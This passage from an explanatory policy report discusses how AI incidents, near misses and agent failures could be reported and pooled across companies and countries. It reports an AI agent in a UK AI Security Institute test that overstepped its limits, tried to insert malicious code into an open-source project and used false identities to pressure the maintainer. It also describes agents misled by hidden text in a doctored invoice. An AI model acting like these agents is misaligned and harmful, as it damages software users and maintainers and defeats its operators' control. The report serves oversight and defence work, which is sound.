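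For example, two online shops might sell the same lamp for 10 euros. One shop's agent always charges 1% less than the other shop, to look cheaper. The second shop's agent charges 5% more than the first, because it delivers faster. Each time both agents adjust, the price rises by about 4% (0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04), so after 20 rounds the lamp costs almost 22 euros.

Each shop's agent has followed a reasonable instruction. Each shop's log shows the competitor's price rising, but that could be due to higher costs, so neither shop would have a reason to report an incident. An investigator would need both shops' instructions to see that the agents caused the rise, so one company's log would not be enough.

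Pooling also reveals repeated small harms. If the doctored invoice cost each of 40 manufacturers only 1,200 euros, each loss might be too small to report. A body with all 40 records could match the account number and warn the banks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes the argument that reporting every incident would help with harms that look insignificant on their own but are severe in total. It also raises the question of whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. A pooling body could keep a separate record for each loss and link the records to one cause.

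*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI, modelled on the bodies through which companies in other industries exchange security warnings. In practice, companies would send such a center short reports in a common format, and it would search them for matches and warn companies and regulators. It would need analysts, secure storage and a way to reach the right person at each company. Membership fees might fund it, and different members could see different amounts of detail.

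A smaller arrangement already exists among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities (Future of Life Institute, 2025), but it is unclear how much they use the agreement. The hidden text might count as a vulnerability, but the smaller agent provider and the payment service would probably not be members. A regulator would not automatically learn anything either, because the Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

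*The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, which the non-profit The Future Society published in May 2026, proposes an international system that governments, international bodies and frontier AI companies would use to detect, prepare for and respond to incidents together. The organisation's wider programme calls for common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing and early warnings. In October, the organisation added that governments need to be able to detect incidents at home and need dedicated channels for warning other countries. Such a system would help if an invoice fraud hit manufacturers in five countries through agents from one provider, since each national regulator would otherwise have only a few of the cases.

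Someone also has to decide when a national problem becomes an international one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for this and proposed a framework that countries could share while keeping their own ways of responding. In a summary of that work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez stresses that the criteria must cover patterns of incidents and specify who has which data at each stage. For example, a rule that applies once the same failure has hit ten companies is useless unless someone can track that failure across companies, and Schwab and colleagues found no public body with that task.

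A body that pools reports from many companies can easily fail because too few join. US aviation has a successful one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes details that identify the reporter, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. But a similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, the aviation model probably would not transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely and harms occur in many industries.

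Voluntary schemes for AI would face the same difficulty. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system that would compare signals across AI laboratories and assign responders before an incident happens. The system would start as a voluntary pilot in the United States, because the agencies named in the paper cannot require incident reports. Matias and Zhang want cheaper reporting and strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. Such standards would be useful if large AI companies paid most of a pooling body's costs.

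Pooled reports could also help attackers, since a detailed account of the doctored invoice would show other fraudsters how to copy it. A central collection of such accounts would also be an attractive target for thieves. To reduce these risks, *AI Security Priorities* proposes anonymising and aggregating reports and limiting who can see them. In the invoice case, banks need the account number immediately and agent providers need to know about the white text, while the public could wait for a summary.

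This is a good answer, but it is less complete for AI than for ordinary software. A company can often repair a software flaw and then publish the details safely. A model's failures are probabilistic and harder to eliminate, so a trick may still work on some agents months after the first warning. The pooling body would have to decide how long to restrict the details, and a long delay would also keep them from researchers who might find a better defence.

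### Harm, near misses and listed actions

All of these designs need a trigger, the kind of event that makes someone send information. Suppose the bank had recognised the fraudster's account and stopped the 48,000-euro payment. The manufacturer would have lost nothing, but the agent would have made the same mistake and might repeat it with an account that no bank recognises.

The table continues the earlier example, in which agents make 200,000 requests a year to pay a new account and 200 of those requests are fraudulent. Suppose banks stop 180 of the fraudulent requests and the other 20 succeed.

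| Trigger | Would anyone report the stopped payment? | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | No, because nobody lost money | 20 |
| Harm or near miss | Yes, if someone works out why the bank refused it | 200 |
| Any request to pay a new account | Yes, automatically | 200,000 |

The figure for near misses could be much higher, because agents also make mistakes unrelated to fraud. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a healthcare estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harmful event. At that rate, 20 losses would come with up to 6,000 near misses. If an official spent 15 minutes on each report, the 20 losses would take five hours a year, the 6,000 near misses would require roughly one full-time official, and the 200,000 listed requests would require about 30.

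Requiring reports only after harm creates little work but misses important warnings. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, argues that the DseWiki incident falls below the EU's threshold because the agents' posts on a dormant website caused none of the listed harms. The law would therefore not have required OpenAI to report an event that OpenAI later said it should have disclosed.

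Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused and investigators found no resulting harm, so a rule that required reports only when harm occurred would have excluded the episode.

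The article recommends near-miss records that organisations can compare. Each record would include the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how someone contained the problem and what effects followed. For the stopped payment, the manufacturer could fill in most of this in a few minutes, but it would first have to learn the reason for the refusal, and a bank may report only that the payment failed.

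Whether regulators receive a report of a near miss also depends on how the reporting rule defines one. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on *control incidents*, in which a highly capable agent takes significant action beyond its limits without direction from an operator or an attacker. The doctored invoice would not count, because an attacker wrote the instruction. A near-miss reporting rule that copied this definition would therefore not cover the stopped payment.

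Companies may also exploit a loose definition of what they must report. Some US states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to research cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*.

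Listing the actions that must be reported avoids most of these arguments, because software can file the report without judging whether anything went wrong. The list would have to include payment requests as well as completed payments, or the stopped payment would go unreported. It would still miss anything its drafters did not anticipate, such as an agent paying the right supplier twice.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests another trigger for reports. Before releasing a frontier AI system, its provider would write a case for why the system does not threaten national security. The provider would then have to report, within 24 hours, any event that weakened a claim in that case. This could also work for ordinary agents. If the agent provider had claimed that its product ignores instructions inside invoices, the stopped payment would disprove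 that claim, and the provider would have to report it even if nobody lost money. But a provider could avoid many reports by claiming very little, so a regulator would have to require certain claims.

Experts at a dialogue disagreed about whether incident management should be precautionary or only respond to harm (The Future Society, 2026). The usual worry about precaution is that officials will receive more reports than they can handle. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that people inside AI companies already have to sort through large numbers of automated alerts, and that AI has no widely adopted system for near misses.

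Regulators can reduce the number of reports they receive by asking for less detail about less serious events. An agent provider could report each loss separately but send near misses as a monthly count with a few typical examples. If the country in the example had 50 providers, officials would receive 600 summaries a year instead of up to 6,000 reports. Companies could keep requests to pay new accounts in their logs, where an investigator could find them if a loss or a monthly summary gave a reason to look.
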